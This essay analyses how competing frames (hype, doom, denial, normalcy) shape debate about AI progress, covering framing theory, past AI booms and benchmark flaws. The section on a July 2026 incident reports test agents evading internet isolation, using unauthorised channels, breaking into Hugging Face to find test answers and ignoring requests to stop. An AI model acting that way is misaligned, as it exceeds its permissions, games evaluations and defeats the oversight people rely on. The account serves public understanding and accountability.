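# Hype or real risk: how competing frames shape public understanding of AI progress

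## What a frame is, and the questions that get confused in debates about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with human thought, such as writing a report, programming or reading a medical scan. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, people who follow much the same news have argued in public about how capable these systems are, how fast they are improving and whether they will do more good than harm. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts how other researchers, also working on the dangers of AI, criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative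 risks while companies were already doing harm. The same year, the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto, which *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) interprets as a call to build faster, with stagnation and regulation as the enemies. Others, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, argue that the systems do not do what their sellers claim.

Communication researchers explain how that can happen with the idea of a *frame*, a way of presenting a subject that selects some aspects of it and so suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do. Robert Entman (1993) gave the standard statement of this idea in *Framing*. He described framing as selection and salience, in which a speaker picks out certain parts of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience.

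Someone who frames a subject may name a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy. Entman's example is American news during the cold war. Reporters presented a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy. A single sentence can do all four. "Regulators must stop careless companies from selling biased hiring software" names a problem (biased hiring), a cause (the companies), a judgement (careless) and a remedy (regulation). Many sentences do none of these things, and a text can have a frame that doesn't include all four.

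What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman observed that in the months before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians and reporters argued over whether to fight Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and hardly mentioned negotiation. Both sides shared a frame that left it out. Similarly, both sides in a debate over whether to build AI faster or slower can take it for granted that someone will build it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects that assumption. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe its philosophy as holding that communities may refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it.

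A frame can be one-sided even when every sentence in it is accurate. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers absorbed it, because they bring their own beliefs to what they read. Whether a claim about AI is true is therefore a separate question from how its presentation affects an audience, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

### Equivalency frames and emphasis frames

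An *equivalency frame* states the same fact in different words. The best-known experiment, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described that option as 400 deaths, 22 per cent chose it.

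An estimate of AI risk can be framed as the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act as their developers intend, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to NDTV Profit (2026). He could have expressed the same estimate as a less than 90 per cent chance that AI will not do so, but the two versions are unlikely to make the same headline.

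An *emphasis frame* draws attention to one aspect of a subject over others. When a hospital adopts diagnostic software, one reporter might write that the software makes fewer mistakes than the doctors do, and another that its mistakes affect patients from one ethnic group more than others. Both may be right, but someone who reads only one article will miss what the other reports.

The difference between equivalency and emphasis frames matters when measuring what frames do. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten of the frames in experiments on political communication are emphasis frames, which are closer to how politicians and journalists talk. But with emphasis frames, the experimenter changes the information along with the presentation. If people who read about extinction end up more worried than people who read about biased hiring, they may simply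 have learned something. Some scholars would give up emphasis frames for this reason. Brugman defends keeping both kinds, partly because equivalency frames can also convey different information. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that a third oppose it, hints at his own opinion, and listeners pick up the hint. They can pick up a similar hint from Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent".

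### What people ask when they ask whether AI is hype

Hype is a claim about a technology's power or speed of progress that goes beyond the evidence for it. This definition is more useful than the word's frequent use as an insult because readers can check whether a claim fits it. They can state the claim in a form that could turn out wrong, then compare it with the evidence that existed when the speaker made it.

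Whether a forecast has held up depends a good deal on what it claimed. Morris (2026) notes in *VET* that self-driving cars have spread much more slowly than forecasters first predicted, even though robotaxis already run in some cities and, according to figures from their operator Waymo, drive more safely than people do. So predictions about what the cars would be able to do have held up better than predictions about how soon everyone would ride in one.

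On this definition, a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true later. Elon Musk has predicted that AI and robots will make work and money irrelevant within about a decade. That is hype because nothing available in 2026 supports a forecast that large, even if it comes true by 2036. The speaker's motive doesn't determine whether a claim is hype either. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that companies talk up AI's dangers to get publicity, to convince investors that the technology is powerful and to persuade regulators to block free competitors. Those incentives are a good reason to check what the companies say, but they don't make it hype, because a salesman with every reason to exaggerate may still be right. A warning can also be hype if it rests on an inflated idea of what the technology can do. The technology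 scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for this.

Even with a clear definition, "is AI hype?" combines several questions. People who ask it may mean what AI systems can do today, how fast they are improving, how widely they are used, or whether their effects are good or bad. The answers can differ, as several of Morris's cases show. In 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because it could find large numbers of serious security flaws in software, so a very capable model was, for a time, little used. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which is strong evidence of its appeal but very little evidence of its accuracy. Software can propose promising drugs quickly, but patient trials and official approval still take as long as before, so research can speed up for years before patients notice.

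Each of these questions needs its own evidence. Tests provide evidence about capability, and the same tests repeated over several years provide evidence about the speed of progress. Usage figures provide evidence about adoption. Deciding whether the effects are good requires counting benefits and damage, then judging whose losses matter and how much, and measurement alone can't settle that judgment. Much of the confusion in public argument comes from answering one question with evidence about another. A person who sees a chatbot make a silly mistake and concludes that progress has stopped is judging the speed of progress from a single observation of capability. An executive who cites a rising test score as proof that AI will soon replace office workers is ignoring the question of adoption.

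### Two maps of the debate

Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, sort public narratives about AI by how they treat its risks. In the existential-risk narrative, future systems could escape human control and, in the extreme case, cause human extinction. Effective accelerationists want companies to develop AI fast because they expect it to solve large problems and put the existential risk at zero or close to it. People who focus on "real, immediate societal risks" are concerned with harms such as deepfake pornography and environmental damage, and regard distant threats as a distraction. Proponents of the balanced-risks narrative see immediate and existential dangers as connected and want policymakers to address them together. A summary from the Hertie School, a co-author's university (*Anita Gohdes*, 2024), adds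 that such narratives may serve commercial or political interests.

This scheme has no category for opinions on whether the technology works. Its names are also not quite neutral, because "balanced" is praise and "real" is the word one side uses for its own concerns.

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris published her VET framework in June 2026 and built that missing opinion into it. The letters stand for three things on which a statement about AI can vary. Valence is how good or bad the speaker takes AI to be, effectiveness is how well the speaker thinks it works, and trajectory is how fast things are moving. Morris divides trajectory again into technical progress, adoption and impact on society. Four common narratives then come out as combinations:

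| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | People Morris names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna; Gary Marcus |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

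Morris uses "Hype" more narrowly than usual, to cover only optimistic claims, so an exaggerated warning would count as Doom. She also argues that Gilardi and colleagues would probably class Normalcy as balanced, and so approve of it, even though its picture of slow change could leave the public unprepared. That classification is doubtful, because their balanced narrative acknowledges existential risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor, by Morris's account, doubt that superintelligence is a meaningful term or a realistic goal.

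Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, does not fit neatly on either map. He doubts that the methods behind today's AI will ever succeed, but he also fears the harm it does. Gilardi and colleagues' map can record his fear but not his doubt. Morris classifies him under Denial, which is about right on her three scores, but a reader who knew only that label would not expect him to take the dangers seriously. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, attacked a popular account of a break-in by OpenAI's systems and recommended a post by Anil Seth, who writes on AI and consciousness. In that post, Seth concedes that the systems "did unexpectedly bad things" and that testing and containment must improve massively.

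Some critics think AI works badly and is spreading fast. Morris notes that many of the people she places under Denial say both, and that the two arguments appear to conflict. But both can be true, because an employer may replace staff with software that does the job worse if it is cheaper or a rival has bought it. Bad software in wide use is exactly what these critics fear. The VET dimensions can record this position as weak effectiveness, slow technical progress and fast adoption, but the four boxes cannot, because Morris combines effectiveness and trajectory into a single axis, which ties weak effectiveness to slow progress. She says she does this for simplicity, but the separate scores are more useful than the names of the boxes.

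The name "Denial" passes judgment on the views it describes, because people can only be in denial about something true. Morris has grounds for that judgment when the claim is that AI is useless. She cites new solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and security flaws that human experts had failed to find, and anyone who still says that AI offers nothing is refusing evidence. But this evidence justifies the label for little beyond that extreme claim. Marcus's claim about current methods is largely a prediction, which later results can refute but which is not yet a denial of anything. Bender and Hanna argue in part about what the word "intelligence" ought to mean. Morris also cites a 2024 work by Narayanan and Kapoor among the Denial texts and their 2025 essay as the model of Normalcy, so the two categories must be hard to separate. And she cites ChatGPT's record growth against the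 claim that AI is not very effective, though that growth is evidence of adoption rather than effectiveness.

Accelerationists use "doomer" in the same way. One interviewee told TechTarget that accelerationists often use the word to dismiss people who worry about AI risk, and called it "basically a group signifier". "Sceptic" is a fairer word than "denier" for someone who doubts what AI can do, because it leaves open whether the doubt is justified.

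Bristow and colleagues object to sorting people into camps. They describe two stereotypes, one of researchers who care only about present social harms and one of researchers who care only about extinction, and then list the questions that divide people in the field: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of the AI companies is antidemocratic, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and how far anyone can steer the technology. Someone's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. For example, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, calls for less attention to superintelligence but states on the same page that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously.

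Bristow and colleagues worry about the practical effects of opinions clustering into exclusive groups. Political scientists call this ideological sorting and regard it as a warning sign that a conflict may turn destructive. When many people hold mixed views, some of them can vouch for a point the other side makes. However, Bristow and colleagues rely more on examples than on counts of opinions, and they concede that positions may correlate with the two stereotypes. If the correlation is strong, the two camps describe all but a few people fairly.

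Another approach is to classify the arguments rather than the people making them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and on 57 interviews with AI professionals, held in two rounds. It identifies three ongoing debates: how developers produce AI, whether a system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. A person can take a side in one of these and have no view on the others. The second debate became heated in the summer of 2026.

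### One break-in, four readings

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step without a person approving each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that cut them off from the internet, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A main reason was that they were looking for answers to the test, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

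A sceptic tries to explain the publicity. Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who places OpenAI's announcement in a campaign that began in 2019, when the company withheld an early language model as too dangerous to release. He says the overt message is that the technology is dangerous, and the underlying message is that it is powerful and worth large investments. But he grants that language models are "getting quite good at identifying security vulnerabilities" and expects them to improve.

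In October, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) went further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking" at all but had followed a logical path after OpenAI failed to restrict them. A similar reading was reasonable in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have regarded the work as cheating. It is harder to hold after OpenAI's August report, which reproduces logged reasoning in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" while it was under way.

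Risk-focused readers see a loss of control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its developers intend, had failed as much as security had. The remedies that follow from this conclusion are closer monitoring, more work on alignment and, where necessary, slower development of new capabilities. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) used much stronger terms, describing three "secret AI civilizations" and a "conspiracy" that humans barely noticed. Marcus attacked this account. The test for hype separates Patel's version from OpenAI's. OpenAI's logs support the claims that agents escaped, cooperated and attacked an outside company. The word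 "civilization" goes far beyond this evidence, since the same logs show agents obstructing one another's work and ignoring requests to stop.

An ethics-focused reader asks who was in charge. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" hide the decisions of OpenAI's managers, and that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in Bavaria, made the same complaint within days of the announcement. He paraphrased the company's message as saying that the model "went rogue, so it's not us to blame" (Straight Arrow, *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

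Ng comes closest to an accelerationist account. NDTV Profit reported that he saw the break-in only as "engineering problems to be solved", and he compared AI to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, also regards AI failures as an engineering matter and, according to Financial Express, dismissed predictions of an AI apocalypse as "complete nonsense". Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a piece on a conservative American site, argues that AI remains a tool and criticises Congress for drifting towards expanding government authority.

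These readings agree on some points and differ on others, so they do not form camps. Townhall would agree with Nguyen and colleagues on little else, but both say the cause was bad decisions by people at OpenAI, as does Ng. Nobody blames the hammer for a dent in the wall, Ng said, and companies have an incentive to plead "my rogue AI did it". He also shares the sceptics' suspicion that talk of doom is good for business. The three disagree about the remedy. Nguyen and colleagues want official investigators to examine how OpenAI designed the tests and what its managers decided, while Townhall is wary of giving government more power and Ng expects engineers to do most of the work. Entman's four functions are useful here because they separate cause from remedy, and people can agree on the cause while disagreeing completely about what to do.

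Some of the dispute is about facts, though, and documents could settle it. Townhall, relaying an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asserts that OpenAI's engineers recognised what the model was doing and chose not to intervene. OpenAI says that one team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the company's technical report as an admission that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page outside analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. The public therefore has only the company's account of May and June, unless the Senate subcommittee, the Federal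 Trade Commission or one of the state attorneys general now investigating obtains the internal records.

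## The case that AI progress is hype

The argument that AI progress is hype combines four claims. AI researchers have promised too much before, and the excitement ended in collapse. The people making today's promises profit from them. The tests that appear to show progress have serious faults. And language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the wrong kind of system to do what their makers expect. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and a good reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

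### The record of past promises

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images. Rosenblatt (1958) announced in his laboratory's bulletin a coming machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". His actual machine was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The New York Times introduced it under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Another report in the newspaper that month said the US Navy expected the machine to one day walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

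A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that it can't perform some easy tasks. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output yes only when exactly one of them is 1. Two zeros give a total of 0 and must produce a no, so the threshold *t* is at least 0. Either input alone must produce a yes, so both weights are greater than *t*. The two weights together are then more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are 1, whatever the weights. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) recounts how researchers largely dropped the approach. Frank Rosenblatt's claims for the perceptron were hype, but he was working on the right idea, since networks with more than one layer don't have the same limit and today's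 language models descend from them.

The next sensation was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. It answered questions typed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, including complicated ones such as whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the thing supporting it. Researchers hoped that its methods would extend to ordinary language, but the methods didn't. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column for Communications of the ACM, that Winograd later admitted he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue, and that the program was unreliable even in its world of blocks.

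Around the same time, the main British funder of university science asked an outsider, the mathematician James Lighthill, to assess the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with every step. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks six moves ahead, counting both sides, faces nearly two billion sequences. Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000, and he recommended comparing such forecasts with the outcomes of earlier ones. After his report, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

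John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who gave AI its name, thought Lighthill had missed the purpose of the field, which was to study problem-solving for its own sake. But in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* he admitted that the inventors of some general problem-solving methods had published predictions that failed, and he wished they would state their hopes "in a more guarded form".

Some of the exaggeration came from the names researchers gave to parts of their programs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who named part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then took the name as evidence of what it did. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and admitted that he had made such mistakes himself. He suggested giving the same code a meaningless label, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone still believed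 it understood something. His warning applies equally to companies that now sell "reasoning" models.

The boom of the 1980s was far larger. Researchers had given up looking for general methods of reasoning and instead interviewed experts and wrote down what they knew as rules, such as which symptoms point to a certain infection. Programs that applied these rules were called *expert systems*. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into specifications for the factory. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. An estimated $1 billion went into expert systems in 1985. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind the approach and a co-founder of three companies, warned that Japan would overtake America in computing unless Washington paid for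 "a kind of space shuttle program" for expert knowledge.

At a conference in 1984, McDermott described a worst case for the next five years in which the US military's self-driving vehicles fail, Japan gives up, every start-up collapses, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund anything called AI. Some people already called this an "AI winter". McDermott thought it unlikely. In the published discussion, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the military's research agency, was even more reassuring and expected government funding to continue. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and by the end of the decade, according to Haigh, the rest was happening as McDermott had described.

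In March 1985, while AI was still well funded, Melanie Mitchell, now a well-known AI researcher, wrote to Popular Computing to complain about press coverage of AI. She thought the field's aims were valid but far off, and that people who promoted it as a triumph would make real progress look insignificant. She quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who said such people were "spending the only capital science has to offer: its good name".

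Expert systems failed for reasons that sceptics of today's AI will recognise. They gave unreliable answers near the edge of what their rules covered. Companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing so. The software also often automated too little of the job to matter. Senator points out that doctors gained little from automatic diagnosis because diagnosis is a small part of their work.

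### Why promises bring in money and then disappointment

Sociologists can explain this pattern without assuming that anyone is lying. A new technology needs money before anybody can show that it works. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that expectations at this stage give a project the momentum it needs to keep investors committed. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown wrote more bluntly that talking up biotechnology "prizes open the accounts of funding agencies and investors". Applicants who make cautious forecasts lose grants to those who make bold forecasts, so applicants learn to make bold ones. Once a funder has paid, the promise becomes a requirement with a budget and a deadline, and the researchers have to deliver what they described when they knew least about it.

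Ten years before the 1984 panel, a colleague had warned one of its members, the Yale professor Roger Schank, that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he could probably do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience. He expected the trouble to start in big companies, which were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the subject. When those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department.

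Schank's view that the press was irrelevant to all this is harder to believe now. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) observes that promises about nanotechnology and AI also circulate on a massive scale in the media. There they reach people who have no way to check them. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter from an expert panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks as its chair, makes this point about generative AI, the first AI that most people have knowingly encountered. In the panel's survey of the field, 79 per cent of those who answered disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Only about a third of respondents answered this part, and people annoyed by hype had the most reason to. The panel also didn't ask whether the public overestimates or underestimates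 AI, although it interpreted the answers as overestimation.

If the sociologists are right, people make large promises whether or not the technology will work, so the size of a promise is poor evidence either way. A promise can even help the technology succeed, because it attracts money for computers and researchers.

### What past hype proves about the present boom

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had only been describing the programs of the day. But he also argued that strong players grasp a position as a whole in a way that programs could not imitate, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. McCarthy, who was optimistic about AI, also predicted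 badly. He lost a £250 bet that chess programs would be much stronger by 1978, and he expected master-level play to depend on programs that could recognise general patterns on the board, whereas Deep Blue won mainly by searching an enormous number of positions.

Lighthill wrote that the recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach" and that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted, but phones now do both. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed programs that learn from random networks in two sentences, on the ground that none had ever succeeded, but today's AI grew out of that approach. In March 2022, Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", deep learning being the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March. Marcus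 can defend his essay because it was largely about reliability, but its title implied that progress would halt, and it didn't. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, placed safe self-driving cars "beyond the immediate horizon" when Waymo was already selling rides in driverless cars.

Earlier AI booms provide a starting estimate of whether the present one will deliver what its promoters promise, but good evidence about the present technology can change that estimate a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone believes one AI boom in five delivers. The odds that the present one will are then one to four. If she sees evidence that is ten times as likely in a boom that delivers as in one that doesn't, the odds become ten to four, or a probability of about 71 per cent. A sceptic who wants to stay near the starting odds has to show that the present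 evidence is weak.

The starting odds are also a guess, because there have been so few booms. Senator counts winters in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. In an earlier column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Haigh argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s. The accounts conflict less if Britain had a winter that America mostly escaped, but then the number of failures depends on the country.

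The argument also depends on which technologies belong in the comparison. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, went from impressive prototypes to start-ups with close ties to universities, and won their inventors the highest prize in computer science. Companies gave up on expert systems, but relational databases became standard and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. Senator mentions the internet, which transformed the world despite a bubble in the late 1990s. He expects the excitement over language models to subside into ordinary use but doesn't rule out that the models will justify it.

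No one can tell from the shape of a boom how far along it is. The consultancy Gartner publishes a well-known curve on which a technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then partly recovers. According to Brooks's panel, Gartner estimated in November 2024 that generative AI had just passed the peak. Senator, writing at least nine months later, described it as just approaching the peak.

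McDermott's 1984 warning has held up better than most forecasts because it was about particular projects, such as vehicles that might not drive and start-ups that might not sell anything. A critic who wants to do as well today has to explain what is wrong with current systems.

### What sellers gain from exaggeration

A company gains when buyers and investors overrate its product. Thais describes a "novelty trap" in which funders offer plenty of money but expect quick results, so researchers exaggerate how fast and original their work is and play down doubts about safety. She recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015 and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said "we can realize this vision right now" in 2017.

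Regulators have caught some sellers making claims they could not support. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", but in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The complaint is a good example of hype in the strict sense, since the Commission only had to show that the company lacked grounds for its claim, whether or not the product worked well.

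Companies have also cheated at research contests. ImageNet, a test of image recognition, allowed each team two submissions a week, to stop teams from tuning their systems to the hidden answers by trial and error. In 2015 the organisers found that the Chinese company Baidu had used extra accounts to submit far more often, and barred it for a year. Thais says Baidu wanted the result for its marketing. Other firms put "AI" on products that have little to do with it, a practice known as AI washing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* (2025), which rejects most of the sceptics' case, concedes that AI washing is widespread and that investors reward it.

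A motive to exaggerate is only a reason to check a claim, and it stops mattering once someone independent has checked it. The Centre for Future Generations repeats a statement by Dane Vahey, an OpenAI employee, that the price of using AI models fell by 99 per cent in 18 months. Vahey had an obvious motive to say this, but the Centre notes that readers can look up OpenAI's old price lists. Nobody outside a company can check a claim about a model it has not released, so it is reasonable to give such claims much less weight. Authors who sell books by promising to expose a fraud also have a motive to exaggerate, so their claims need checking too.

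Companies' incentives probably do more damage through selective reporting than through lies. A company that has run twenty tests can publish accurate results from only the five that make its model look good.

### What a test score measures

Most evidence about capability comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. A model can score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Thais cites a study by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao of a test in which a model had to pick the assumption that makes an argument work. Google's language model BERT was right 77 per cent of the time, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that it was relying on giveaway words such as "not". When they rewrote the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance.

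Doubts about benchmarks extend even to programming, where running a model's code shows whether it works. One of the most widely quoted programming benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. OpenAI, which had helped to create the benchmark, published an audit of it in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

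The audit found two faults, which distort scores in opposite directions. The first is *contamination*, which raises scores. The projects are public, so developers may train models on text that includes past repairs, and a model can then recall a repair instead of working one out. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks. The second fault is faulty tests, which lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and in at least 59.4 per cent of these the tests rejected correct solutions. For example, a test may call a new function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

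Since 59.4 per cent of the 138 audited tasks is 82, about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark may reject correct work. A model that solved every task without having seen the answers would probably score around 84 per cent, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen them. The 59 per cent figure cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models failed. For the same reason, the audit was likely to miss tests that are too lenient, which models tend to pass.

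OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and judged about 30 per cent of its tasks to be broken. With that many broken tasks, a very good programmer and a mediocre one could get the same score. A model that scores 60 per cent solved 60 of the 70 sound tasks in every hundred (86 per cent) if it failed all the broken ones, but only 30 (43 per cent) if it passed them all.

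Sceptics who point to broken benchmarks have therefore shown only that the scores are uncertain. Their argument usually also requires that the errors favour the models. Contamination does raise scores, and it is likely to get worse because each new model trains on more recent text, which contains more of the answers. Overly strict tests lower scores. The audits also count against the view that companies publish only what flatters them, although a company loses little by retiring a test on which its models can hardly improve.

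A sound benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. When GPT-4 did well on the American bar exam, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The Centre for Future Generations replies that evaluators increasingly compare AI directly with professionals in medical diagnosis, legal work and scientific research. These comparisons are a better test, though evaluators still tend to choose tasks with a clear beginning and end and an answer they can mark.

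### Whether language models are the wrong kind of machine

Some sceptics would not be persuaded by perfect benchmark scores, because they object to what the systems are. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in 2021 by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, argued that such a model stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper concerns the environmental impact of large models and the prejudices in their training text, but it is best known for its title, in which "stochastic" means governed by chance.

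The reasoning behind this comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. They define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to do. Text contains only the words, so they argue that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn meaning. In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick. On this view, readers find sense in a model's text because they are used to dealing with speakers who mean something.

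People who quote the parrot argument often move between two claims. The first is about the meaning of "understanding". If understanding requires contact with the world, then a model that learned only from text doesn't understand, and no test result could show otherwise. The second is about what models will be able to do, and it can be proved false. Bender and Koller, for example, predicted that no pure language model could do even a sum in words as simple as three plus five. The same year, OpenAI described GPT-3, a pure language model that added two-digit numbers almost without error. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks, the problem posed in the octopus thought experiment, though their training text is now full of discussions of it.

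More recent systems are further from what Bender and Koller described. Developers now also reward a model when its program passes a test or its answer to a mathematical problem is right, and they let it run code and search the web, so it gets some feedback from outside the text. A defender of the parrot argument can therefore say that it was never about these systems, but then it no longer supports dismissing the products on sale today, which is what people mostly use it for.

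The mathematical solutions and security flaws that Morris cites are harder still to reconcile with the claim about ability. A model can't have copied the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, although it may have combined known methods, as mathematicians also do. Whether an attack on a security flaw works, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face in July, doesn't depend on a charitable reader finding meaning in the model's output.

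In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna keep the old description of chatbots, calling them "synthetic text extruding machines", but focus more on the people who sell them. They regard "AI" as a marketing term that lumps together unrelated technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Brooks's panel quotes, compare this to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines, in which case almost anything people said about vehicles would be false of most of them. Bender and Hanna tell readers who see an impressive demonstration to ask what exactly the system is automating, how it was evaluated and who benefits.

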